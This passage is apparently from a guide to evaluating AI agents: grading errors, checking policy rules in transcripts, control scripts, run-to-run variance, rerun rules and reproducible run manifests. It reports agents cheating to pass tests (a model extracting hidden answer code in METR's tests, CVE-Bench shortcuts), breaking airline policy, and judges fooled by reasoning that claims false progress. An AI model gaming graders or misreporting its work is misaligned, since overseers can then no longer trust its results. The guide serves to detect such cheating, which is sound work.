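Other CORE-Bench tasks were ambiguous, and the grader rejected a reasonable interpretation. The developers removed one task, which needed a dataset that was no longer online. These faults were less apparent when the benchmark was new and the best agents scored around 20%. As agents improve, grading errors may account for a larger share of the remaining failures, so evaluators should read those trials by hand. They should also read a sample of passes, because correcting wrongful failures alone can only raise the score.

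Evaluators sometimes can't tell whether an unexpected solution is correct. On a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic considers the result better for the customer, but the grader failed it. The evaluator should decide such cases from the written policy. If the policy permits the solution, the list of expected results was incomplete. If the airline would want to forbid it, the evaluator should correct the policy before the next run.

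### Checking the rules in the transcript

To find τ-bench trials like the fourth outcome, Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 judge each transcript on six questions. These included whether the agent followed the policy, described it accurately and did what it claimed to have done. A successful trial kept its pass only if the judge found no violation. On the airline tasks, success rates fell sharply:

| Agent | Original success rate | Success rate without violations |
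|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% |

On the retail tasks, the stricter rule also reversed the ranking of two models. Mistral-Large-3 had led Kimi-K2-Thinking 68% to 61%, but trailed it 16% to 27% once violations counted.

Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline trials that had lost their pass and agreed with about 94 to 95% of the judge's decisions for each model. They didn't measure how many violations the judge missed in the other trials. The rule is also very strict, because a small misstatement of policy removes a pass just as an unauthorized charge does. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) similarly found a violation in 48 of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet trials with perfect τ²-bench scores. It counted missed procedural steps as violations, such as failing to verify the result of an action, though these don't always harm a customer.

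The customers in the test also affect how often agents break rules. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) examined 13 τ-bench airline tasks in which the customer pushes the agent to violate policy, and counted how often each agent gave in. An airline with many insistent customers would want to know this rate as well as the overall score.

### Rules instead of fixed sequences

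A grader could compare the agent's tool calls with a recorded correct sequence, but agents can do the same job in different ways. In the hotel task, Microsoft points out, an agent might open the support ticket first, skip a redundant lookup or retry one that failed. Anthropic has also found such tests too brittle. The grader should check the rule itself:

```
for every charge_fee call:
  1. an earlier agent message told the customer the amount
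  2. a customer message after that, but before the call, agreed to it
  3. the booking and amount in the call match what the customer agreed to
```

An agent can now look up B17 any number of times, but a person or a model still has to decide whether "Fine, whatever" counts as consent.

Model judges can rely too heavily on the agent's stated reasoning. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrote the reasoning in recorded web-browsing trials without changing the actions or the pages the agents saw. The judges then passed more of the failed trials, especially when the new text claimed progress that the agent had not made. Warning the judges, giving them a rubric or letting them reason for longer only partly reduced the effect. The stronger defences also made the judges reject more successful trials, and so did removing the agent's reasoning altogether.

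That is a drawback of keeping reasoning away from graders, but narrower questions can reduce it. To judge consent, a model needs only the agent's question about the fee, the customer's reply and the charge. It should also quote the words in which the customer agreed. Code can then check that the quotation comes from a customer message sent before the charge, so an agent can't pass the check merely by writing "the customer has agreed".

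The judge may still misread a real quotation, such as "Yes, I see there's a fee." Anthropic recommends letting judges answer "Unknown", having each judge grade a single aspect, and comparing their decisions with those of human experts. A person should review the unknown cases, which should not count as passes by default.

Judges also make mistakes when nobody is trying to influence them. In WebArena, a set of web tasks, one judge accepted a travel time of 45 plus 8 minutes when the correct total was 63 minutes, a comparison that code would handle better.

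### Controls to run before any model

Scripts with known results can test the grader before the evaluator spends money on a model. For the ordinary B17 task, the results should be:

| Script | What it does | State check | Consent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Gets consent, moves B17 and charges the fee | Pass | Pass |
| Different valid route | Looks up B17 twice, gets consent and charges before moving it | Pass | Pass |
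| Idle agent | Ends the conversation immediately | Fail | Pass |
| Random agent | Calls tools with random valid inputs | Almost always fail | Fail if it charges |
| Data dumper | Prints every booking and flight | Fail | Pass |
| Careless agent | Does the task correctly but also moves B16 | Fail | Pass |
| Hasty agent | Charges the fee, then asks | Pass | Fail |

The script that already checked each generated starting state can serve as the reference solution. A different valid sequence of actions can reveal a check that accepts only one order.

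A random agent may occasionally pass the state check. Suppose it moves one of the three bookings to one of five flights, then charges the 40-dollar fee to one of the three bookings. Its chance of producing the correct table is 1/3 × 1/5 × 1/3, or about 2%. Over 200 similar tasks, about four passes would be normal, while 40 would suggest that the grader is broken. Requiring consent should remove the lucky passes too.

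*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* also runs its checks on the starting state. If a task that requires a change already passes, its check is wrong. A refusal task will always pass the state check because the agent is supposed to leave the state unchanged, so the scoring must also require an explanation to fail an agent that does nothing.

Controls should test for faults like the two that Zhu and colleagues found in CVE-Bench, the software vulnerability test. For one kind of database attack, the grader checked the log for a SLEEP command, even though the database might never have executed it. This raised measured performance by 32.5 percentage points. For another attack, agents had to make a web application contact a forbidden server, but they could pass by contacting the server themselves. Repeated trial runs exposed this shortcut because agents kept passing.

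### Trials in which the agent cheated

Evaluators also need a rule for agents that pass by cheating. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same scaffold. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes half the time. The result depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating attempts:

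| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, which is partly why the interval is so wide.

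A simpler example shows what each rule measures. In 100 airline trials, an agent passes 60 honestly, fails 30 honestly and passes 10 by copying the expected table:

| Treatment of the 10 trials | Score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 60/100 = 60% | How often the agent did the task within the rules |
| Discard | 60/90 = 67% | Success when it didn't cheat |
| Count as successes | 70/100 = 70% | How often it produced the required table by any means |

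If the evaluator found every case of cheating, the agent's success rate without cheating is probably between 60 and 70%, because it might have solved anywhere from none to all of the ten tasks without copying. Discarding those ten trials gives a figure within this range, but it is a good estimate only if the ten tasks were as easy as the others. Agents may cheat mainly on tasks they can't solve, and discarding the trials would then make the agent look better than it is.

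The evaluator must choose the rule for handling cheating before the first run. Otherwise it can pick the result it prefers, or search a rival model's transcripts for cheating more thoroughly than a favoured model's. The written rule should define cheating, say how reviewers will look for it and apply equally to every model. It should also cover failed attempts to cheat. For example, an agent might search for the expected table, find nothing and then do the job properly. That trial could reasonably pass in a test of capability, but it should fail in a test of whether the agent follows rules. Publishing the alternative scores alongside the chosen one shows readers how much the choice of rule affects the results.

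### Recomputing scores from stored trials

Suppose the evaluator discovers after a run that its expected tables ignore the airline's 24-hour fee waiver. If it saved each trial's starting state, final state and transcript, it can correct the tables and grade every trial again without calling a model. Agents that rightly waived the fee will now pass, and those that charged it will fail. If it saved only the scores, it has to repeat the trials, and the provider may have changed or withdrawn the models by then.

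The same files let the evaluator calculate the score under each rule for cheating. They also let other people check manual corrections, such as those on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard. The evaluator should label every new score with the version of the grader that produced it and keep the old scores available. The evaluator should also regrade all the agents, because correcting only one could change the ranking unfairly.

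Regrading can fix an error in the grader but not one in the instructions the agents received. Anthropic describes tasks in METR's time-horizon tests that asked agents to reach a stated score, while the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instructions and stopped at the stated score therefore failed. Regrading with "at least" in place of "more than" would correct those results. If the instructions had named the wrong score, the agents would have worked towards the wrong goal, and only new trials could show what they would have done with the right one.

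## Repeating runs and stating how far a score can be trusted

Regrading stored trials with the same code gives the same score, but rerunning the trials usually gives a different one. An airline agent that passes 60 of 100 tasks on Monday may pass 57 on Tuesday with the same model, scaffold, seeds and starting tables. Unless evaluators know how large such differences normally are, they can't tell whether a new version of the agent scored higher because it is better or by chance.

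### Why temperature zero doesn't make a model repeat itself

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token. The *temperature* setting controls how random the choice among them is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so its output should be the same every time. At higher temperatures, a sampling seed can fix the random draws. But the probabilities can change slightly from one call to the next, even at temperature zero or with a fixed seed.

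These changes come from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the sum. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in BF16, a common 16-bit format. Just above 1, BF16 can represent only steps of about 0.008:

```
(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1  =  0.0043 + 1   ->  1.0078
(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027  =  1 + 0.0027   ->  1
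```

Providers process many customers' requests together in a batch. The batch size affects how the graphics processor (GPU) splits up its sums, and so the order of addition. As a result, the airline agent's next token can depend on how many other customers are using the model at that moment. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) argues that this dependence is the main reason hosted models give different outputs for the same input.

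Yuan and colleagues instead blame the unpredictable timing of parallel threads on the GPU. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this explanation. It multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got exactly the same result each time. Yuan and colleagues' measurements are compatible with either explanation, because the team varied the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size, all of which can change the order of addition.

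To see how much the text varies, Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

The effect on scores can be large when a test is small and the answers are long. Yuan and colleagues ran models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the accuracy of one small reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, or nearly three problems. With 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation was zero. The order of addition can still vary at that precision, but the rounding errors are so small that they rarely change which token is most probable.

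An evaluator who uses a commercial model usually can't choose the batch, the GPU or the number format. The provider may also send calls to different hardware or serve a new version under an old model name, as Together AI did with DeepSeek R1.

### What exact repetition costs

The remedy is to make the order of addition independent of the batch. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the GPU programs, or *kernels*, for normalization, matrix multiplication and attention, the three operations where the order matters. Ordinary attention kernels divide a long text into however many parts will keep the GPU busy. The new kernel uses parts of a fixed length, such as 256 tokens, so a text of 1,000 tokens always becomes three parts of 256 and one of 232.

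With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the kernels increased the time to generate 1,000 short outputs from 26 seconds to 42, or by about 62%.

Later work has reduced the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. SGLang also makes sampling repeatable above temperature zero by deriving the random noise from a hash of the seed, much like the keyed draws for environment seeds. vLLM, another serving program, offers batch-invariant computation as an option.

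Averages can hide slowdowns for other users. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for deterministic output could cut the throughput of a whole batch by 56%. In *Detent* (2026), Xin, Feng and colleagues kept the fast kernels and fixed only the values that the software uses to choose between them. They report the best recent figures, 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the serving programs' own deterministic modes. These are the developers' own measurements, on two open-weight models and with tuning for each load.

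*Vosti* (2026) points out that the scheduler and the cache can also change the kernels' inputs, so the whole serving system has to be deterministic, not just the kernels.

Exact repetition helps with debugging but not with measuring a success rate, because five identical transcripts contain no more information than one. An evaluator with a deterministic server should therefore use a different sampling seed for each trial and record the seeds, so that the trials differ but any of them can be rerun exactly.

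### How one token changes a whole trial

A few different words can matter more in an agent trial than in an essay about Feynman, because they can change the agent's next action, which changes the next observation and everything that follows. For example, the airline agent might write "There is a $40 fee, is that OK?" in one trial and "Changes cost $40. Shall I go ahead?" in another. The simulated customer may answer "OK" to the first and ask why there is a fee after the second.

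*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* describes a SWE-bench Verified task in which Qwen3-32B had to change how Django, a web framework, loops over pages of results. Two runs at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the model searched one file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory, examined more of the code and solved the task.

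Setting the temperature to zero delays divergence between runs but doesn't prevent it. For DeepSWE-preview, a model tuned for programming, two runs first differed at a median of token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature zero. Longer trials are also more likely to diverge. If each call had a 2% chance of producing a different action, 64% of trials would have diverged after 50 calls (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

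### The spread between single runs

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) tested three models, each with two scaffolds and two temperature settings. It ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which gave 60,000 trajectories. Within a combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

| Model and scaffold | Temperature | Mean score | Standard deviation between runs |
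|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 1.8 points |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 1.0 point |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 1.0 point |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% | 1.1 points |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0 | 63.8% | 1.6 points |

Temperature zero didn't reduce the spread for any combination of model and scaffold, and it lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points. An evaluator who chooses it for reproducibility may therefore get a worse agent without getting a more stable score. The models tested are weaker than today's best, and neither scaffold shortens its context, so the size of the spread may not carry over to agents that use compaction.

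At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, an evaluator needs about nine runs per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36 runs. These figures apply to a benchmark with 500 tasks. With 100 similar tasks, each run would be noisier, and detecting a 2-point improvement would take about 45 runs.

### Noise from machines and hosting companies

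Repeated runs average out differences that vary from run to run. They can't correct for a machine that is too small every time. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports an experiment with one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose tasks come with recommended amounts of memory and processing power. Anthropic tried six settings, from a strict limit at the recommended amount to no limit at all:

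| Limit | Trials with infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

With the strict limit, a brief spike in memory use could kill a container. Tripling the limit prevented most of these crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the agents that had crashed weren't going to solve the task anyway. Raising the limit further increased the score by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so the extra memory was now helping agents solve tasks. In one statistics task, some models start by installing many Python packages, which fails under a tight limit before they have written any code, while others do the mathematics with the standard library and don't need the extra memory.

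The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score on 227 problems by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed amount and a higher limit at which the container stops, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. It also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and match.

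The company that hosts an open-weight model can also affect its score. Epoch AI, which runs benchmarks independently, sent the same 198 GPQA-Diamond science questions to several models through different hosts. Every model's score varied by host, and hosts served the new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers, and some allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. With gpt-oss-120b, one host didn't receive the reasoning-effort setting, so all three effort levels performed the same.

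Epoch AI retried each failed call up to three times and, if it still failed, scored it as a wrong answer. A host's lower score can therefore reflect worse answers, failed calls, or both. That is reasonable for someone choosing a host, but a score for the model itself shouldn't include the hosting company's outages.

The choice of scaffold can also make a large difference. On SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed the result by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Changing the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond had less effect, with averages between 74% and 80%, no more than the variation between runs with identical settings. Epoch AI also cites a claim by the model developer MiniMax that using its own interface instead of the standard one raised the τ-bench score by 23 points. Epoch AI doesn't explain the gap, but an interface that drops the model's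 earlier reasoning could lower the score.

### One score, two standard errors

Suppose an airline agent scores 60% on 100 tasks. Its score on other tasks of the same kind is harder to predict than its score on a second run of the same tasks, because those 100 may happen to be easier or harder than usual. An airline is probably more interested in the score on other tasks, since its future customers won't be the ones in the test.

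The calculation needs two variances. Each task has its own true chance of success. The *between-task variance* measures how much these chances differ from task to task. The *within-task variance* measures how much the result of a single trial varies by luck; for a task with chance p, it is p(1 − p), averaged over the tasks. With n tasks and k trials of each, the variance of the mean score is:

```
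for new tasks of the same kind:   (between + within / k) / n
for the same tasks again:         within / (k × n)
```

The standard error is the square root. With a between-task variance of 0.16 and a within-task variance of 0.08, the airline agent's standard errors are:

| Tasks | Trials per task | For new tasks | For the same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 4.9 points | 2.8 points |
| 100 | 5 | 4.2 points | 1.3 points |
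| 100 | 20 | 4.0 points | 0.6 points |
| 500 | 1 | 2.2 points | 1.3 points |

Running more trials per task soon stops improving the estimate of how the agent will do on new tasks. Even with unlimited trials, the standard error would stay at 4 points, because the 100 tasks are only a sample of those the agent could face. Running 500 tasks once each gives a much better estimate for new tasks than running 100 tasks five times each, and it is no worse for predicting the score when the same tasks are run again. Since the airline's generator can make new tasks with almost no effort, the evaluator should usually add tasks before adding trials per task.

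The evaluator needs at least two trials on some tasks, because a single trial can't separate a hard task from bad luck. To estimate the score's standard error for new tasks, the evaluator divides the standard deviation of the 100 task averages by the square root of 100. To estimate the error for rerunning the same tasks, it first estimates the within-task variance by averaging s(1 − s) × k/(k − 1) over the tasks with repeated trials, where s is the share of a task's trials that succeeded and k is the number of trials.

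With five trials per task, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52 to 68% for new tasks and from 57.5 to 62.5% for the same tasks. A report that gives "60% ± 2.5" without specifying that the interval applies only to the same tasks will mislead an airline that wants to know about future customers. Both formulas also assume that the tasks are independent. If the evaluator made the 100 tasks by changing the names in five templates, they contain much less information than 100 independent tasks would, and the evaluator should calculate the error from the five template averages.

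*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes reporting the intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that comes from differences between tasks. Here it is 0.16/0.24, or 67%. A high value means the agent tends to pass or fail the same tasks each time. But the measure also depends on the tasks, since almost any agent would get a high value on a benchmark of trivial and impossible tasks.

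### Comparing two agents on the same starts

When two agents run from the same starting states, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, and much of the error cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

Suppose two airline agents both have the variances given above, and their chances of success on each task have a correlation of 0.8. The standard error of the difference between their scores, for new tasks, is:

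| | One trial per task | Five trials per task |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent gets its own random 100 tasks | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Both agents get the same 100 tasks | 4.7 points | 3.1 points |

If one agent leads by 8 points after five trials per task, the 95% interval for the lead is −4 to 20 points when the agents are tested on different tasks and 2 to 14 when they are tested on the same tasks. Only the second result is good evidence that the leader is better. Using the same tasks also makes repeated trials more worthwhile, because the choice of tasks accounts for less of the remaining error.

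To get the standard error of the difference between the two agents' scores, the evaluator subtracts one agent's success share from the other's on each task, then divides the standard deviation of the 100 differences by the square root of 100. This doesn't require knowing the correlation. Treating the two scores as independent would lose most of the benefit of using the same tasks.

Paired trials should also run under similar machine conditions. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the provider's response times do, though it hasn't measured the effect. If one agent runs on a quiet Sunday and the other on a busy Monday, the difference between their scores will include any effect of the day. Alternating the two agents' trials avoids this.

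### pass@k and pass^k

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time or fails each of them occasionally. Two other measures do. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k trials at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. With a 75% chance of success per trial, three trials give:

```
pass@3 = 1 − 0.25³ = 98%
pass^3 = 0.75³     = 42%
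```

The evaluator has to calculate both measures for each task and then average each one across tasks. An agent that always passes three-quarters of the tasks and never passes the rest also averages 75%, but its pass@3 and pass^3 are both 75%.

If an agent passed c of m trials at a task, the usual estimates count how many groups of k trials contain a success, or contain only successes:

```
pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)
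pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)
```

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from m. An agent that passes 6 of 10 trials has a pass^3 of C(6, 3)/C(10, 3) = 20/120, or 16.7%. Cubing its success rate of 0.6 would give 21.6%, but with only ten trials this method overestimates pass^3 on average.

In the SWE-bench Verified runs by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym scaffold solved 34.4% of tasks on average. In five attempts, it would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once (pass@5) and 15.5% every time (pass^5). If every task had been equally hard for it, these figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%, so its success depended mostly on the task. Chance still affected many results, since about 37% of tasks would be solved in some of the five attempts but not all.

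pass@k suits work where someone can cheaply recognize a correct attempt and discard the others, such as a program that has to pass a reliable set of tests. It doesn't suit the airline, which can't charge a customer three times and keep the best result. The airline should look at the average success rate, which is the share of customers served correctly, and at pass^k, which shows how consistently the agent handles the same request. pass@k rises and pass^k falls as k grows, so neither means anything unless the report gives k.

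### When to rerun a trial

Some trials fail because a server went down or a container never started. Running them again is fair, but a careless rule for reruns gives the agent extra attempts. The airline agent above averages 60%. If the evaluator reran every failed trial once and kept the better result, the expected score would rise to 68%, which is the agent's pass@2. The gain of 0.08 equals the within-task variance.

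A subtler version of this error is easy to make in good faith. Suppose a harmless network delay occurs in 20 of 100 trials, and 12 of those 20 pass. The evaluator checks only the failures for technical problems, finds the eight with delays and reruns them. On average 1.6 of them will now pass, which raises the score by 1.6 percentage points even though the delay didn't cause the failures. Rerunning all 20 would leave the expected number of passes at 12, because some of the trials that passed the first time would fail the second.

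The test for a rerun must therefore look at the cause of the problem and ignore the result. The evaluator should write the rules before the first trial and apply them to every trial and every agent:

| What happened | What to do |
|---|---|
| The container didn't start, or the starting state had the wrong hash | Rerun |
| The provider was still unavailable after a fixed number of retries | Rerun from a fresh start |
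| The host machine failed | Rerun every unfinished trial on it |
| The agent exceeded a memory, time or step limit stated in the task | Count as a failure |
| The model refused or made an invalid tool call | Count as a failure |
| The grader crashed | Grade the stored files again |

Memory errors are the hardest to classify. If an agent stayed within its stated memory limit but the machine ran out because of other trials, the evaluator should rerun the trial. If the agent's own program used too much memory, the error counts as the agent's failure. The evaluator can distinguish the two cases only if the harness logs each container's memory use.

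Code should apply the rerun rules to the logs wherever possible. A person has to decide the unclear cases, preferably someone who can't see the score or the agent's name and has no stake in the outcome. The rules should also limit the number of reruns, such as to two per trial, because an agent whose behaviour triggers an error that permits a rerun could otherwise get many extra attempts. The evaluator should keep the original transcripts and publish how many reruns each agent had and why.

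Dropping crashed trials instead of rerunning them can inflate a score. Suppose 6 of 100 trials crash and the agent passes 56 of the other 94. Its score without the crashed trials is 59.6%. But if most of the crashed trials would have failed anyway, as Anthropic found on Terminal-Bench, rerunning them might add only one pass, for a score of 57%.

Epoch AI doesn't publish a score on its benchmarking hub until no errors remain, "except in pathological cases". Evaluators can't always clear every error. According to Epoch AI, infrastructure problems meant OpenAI could run only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it tested o3 and o4-mini. If an agent passed 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% (if it failed every missing task) to 71.4% (if it passed them all). An evaluator who can't complete some trials should publish this range along with the score.

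## Auditing a surprising result and reporting a run so that others can repeat it

Suppose the airline agent scores 54% in October and 61% in November, after the provider updates its model. The new model may be better, but someone may also have changed the grader, and some trials may have started from the wrong table. To find out, an auditor needs an exact list of what ran each time and the stored files to check it against.

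### The run manifest

A *run manifest* lists the versions, settings, seeds and hashes that identify a run. For the October run, it could contain these entries:

| Field | October entry | What a reader can't rule out without it |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | Commit 4c19e0; 200 held-out starts, five trials each | The score comes from an easier subset |
| Grader | Commit a83f2d | A change in the grader raised the score |
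| Environment image | SHA-256 digest, not the name `airline:latest` | The same name now fetches different software |
| Environment seeds | Salted hash of the generator and seeds, published October 1 | The evaluator swapped some starts after seeing the results |
| Starting states | 200 expected hashes; a mismatch stops the trial | An earlier trial had already moved the booking |
| Model | `gpt-6.1-sol`, OpenAI account eval-1, October 6 and 7; no sampling seed | The provider changed the model behind the name |
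| Reasoning and compaction | High effort; reasoning from all turns sent back; compaction at 100,000 tokens, never reached | The agent lost its plan between calls |
| Scaffold | Commit 77b1c4; hash of the instructions; three tools | A new prompt raised the score |
| Simulated customer | Model name, dates and hash of its instructions | The customer became easier to satisfy |
| Limits | 40 steps, 10 minutes and 2 GB of memory per trial | The agent had more time or memory |
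| Network | Airline tools only; a test connection to the internet failed before every trial | The agent found answers online |
| Reruns and exclusions | 7 reruns (5 containers that didn't start, 2 provider outages); no exclusions | Failed trials got a second chance |
| Logs | Last hash of each trial's log | Someone edited a transcript |

Recording the code commits used in a run is as important as recording its settings. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce a world model, a program that learns to predict how its environment will change. Four deviations from the original mattered, and none was visible in the configuration files because the code set those values. The researchers found three only by reading the original data loader and training script line by line.

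Environment seeds and sampling seeds need separate entries. *MC-EvoBench* (2026), a test of Minecraft agents, uses world seed 31 throughout and agent seeds 5100 to 5104. With a single "seed" field, a reader couldn't tell that all five repetitions used the same world. A label such as "seed0" only identifies a record. The rerun entry lets readers check how many trials the score is based on. For this reason, *RoboSeed* (2026) proposes a release protocol for robot evaluations that includes reporting retries and exclusion rules.

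The harness should write the manifest from the values it used. The network entry should also include a measurement of actual network access, because a policy of "no internet access" describes only what the evaluator intended.

### What published papers leave out

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, started from two SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model that differed by about ten points. After spending an afternoon reading both reports and the benchmark's code, they still couldn't tell which score to cite. They defined five fields that a report should fill in and scored twelve well-known benchmark papers on each, giving 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none.

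| Field | Eight agent benchmarks | Four single-answer benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold, tools, limits and environment image | 0.44 | Doesn't apply |
| Model, sampling and run date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures by type | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers reported the tokens, time or money its model calls used, and none identified its environment image by digest. Most also omitted the seed, the token limit and the run date. Only AgentBench gave structured counts of failures by type.

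In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's own figures, the scaffold field raises the agent average, which would be 0.36 without it, although they suggest that the field lowers it. The agent papers score lower on cost, benchmark version and failure counts, and slightly higher on model, sampling and run date.

The individual scores are also uncertain, because one person assigned them in a single pass. SWE-bench and AgentBench both reported greedy decoding with one attempt per task, and neither named the software that ran its open-weight models, yet SWE-bench got 0.5 for this field and AgentBench got 1. All twelve papers introduced benchmarks, some of them years ago, so the audit is weak evidence about how evaluators report results today. The missing digests and costs are harder to dispute, because they don't depend on how the scorer distinguished partial from full disclosure.

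The proposed format includes token counts, cost and failure counts, all of which the airline should publish with its manifest. It has no fields for retained reasoning, compaction, network access, environment seeds or reruns. Two reports in this format could look almost the same even if their runs differed in the settings that produced GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores.

*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that hasn't yet been peer reviewed, proposes a "minimal reproducible evaluation package". It consists of exact commits for the environment and tasks, logs detailed enough to replay, failures sorted by type, confidence intervals, and a statement of which conditions the evaluation tested. The package includes evidence that a manifest only points to, such as the logs, but the survey's short description of it doesn't mention the model's version or the date of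 the run. The airline needs both the package's contents and the manifest's entries. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) proposes a vendor-neutral format for agent evaluations, but it is still at an early stage.

Someone who didn't build the package should try it before publication. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a safety benchmark for enterprise agents, reports a trial by a language model agent that had taken no part in the construction. The agent started from an empty container and at first couldn't copy the code, because the bundle depended on an earlier commit that was missing. Once it had that commit, all 108 reference trajectories matched the stored scores and tool-call counts. The agent also documented 11 obstacles. The paper acknowledges that this wasn't an independent replication, but the trial caught the missing commit while the package was still internal.

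### An order of checks

When a score looks wrong, the evaluator should start with checks that need only stored files:

| Check | What a clean result rules out | What a bad result points to |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rescore the stored trials with the original grader | A calculation error, or a grader that someone changed without recording it | The scoring code |
| 2. Compare the two manifests | Any recorded change apart from the model | Each difference, as a possible cause |
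| 3. Verify the starting hashes | Leftover state in anything the hash covers | The reset |
| 4. Replay a sample of the old actions in the new environment | A change in how the tools respond to those actions | The clock, a service or the tool code |
| 5. Run the control agents | The grading faults that the controls test for | The grader or a badly built task |
| 6. Change one reasoning setting | A large effect from that setting | Reasoning that the agent kept in one run and lost in the other |
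| 7. Read transcripts | Cheating, leaks or refusals common enough to appear in the sample | Whatever the reader finds |

The first three checks take minutes and cost almost nothing. The fourth and fifth need the environment but not the tested model, and the sixth needs many new trials. Reading transcripts comes last because the earlier checks show which ones to open, though skimming five or ten at the start can save time.

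Evaluators should keep checking after they find one fault, because a rise in score can have several causes. They should also run the first three checks on results that look normal. If they audit only the scores they don't believe, they will miss errors that produce the score they expected.

Long trials make the last check difficult. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) examined a single research trial in which an agent and its 79 sub-agents generated 13 million tokens. The sub-agents generated 89% of them, so an auditor who read only the main agent's log would have missed most of the activity.

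A judge model can label such transcripts, but the labels depend on the model, the category definitions and how much text it judges at a time. To make the analysis repeatable, Pilditch and colleagues recommend keeping the transcripts, the rule for selecting them, the category definitions, the judge's settings, the analysis code and the labels. Others can then examine the labels without new model calls. However, a second run of the judge may produce different labels, and labels that several judges agree on may still be wrong.

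### A rise from 54% to 61%

The airline's two runs had 1,000 trials each, with 540 passes in October and 610 in November. The evaluator kept the seeds secret after October so that it could test both models from the same 200 starting states.

Rescoring each run with its own grader gives 54% and 61% again, so the arithmetic was right. The manifests differ in three places:

```
                 October            November
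model            gpt-6.1-sol        its successor
grader           a83f2d             b60e17 (adds the 24-hour fee waiver)
hash mismatch    stop the trial     log a warning
```

The evaluator grades October's stored trials again with the November grader. Twenty-eight trials in which the agent rightly waived the fee now pass, and 8 in which it wrongly charged the fee now fail. October's score rises to 560 passes, or 56%, so the change in grader accounts for 2 points of the gap.

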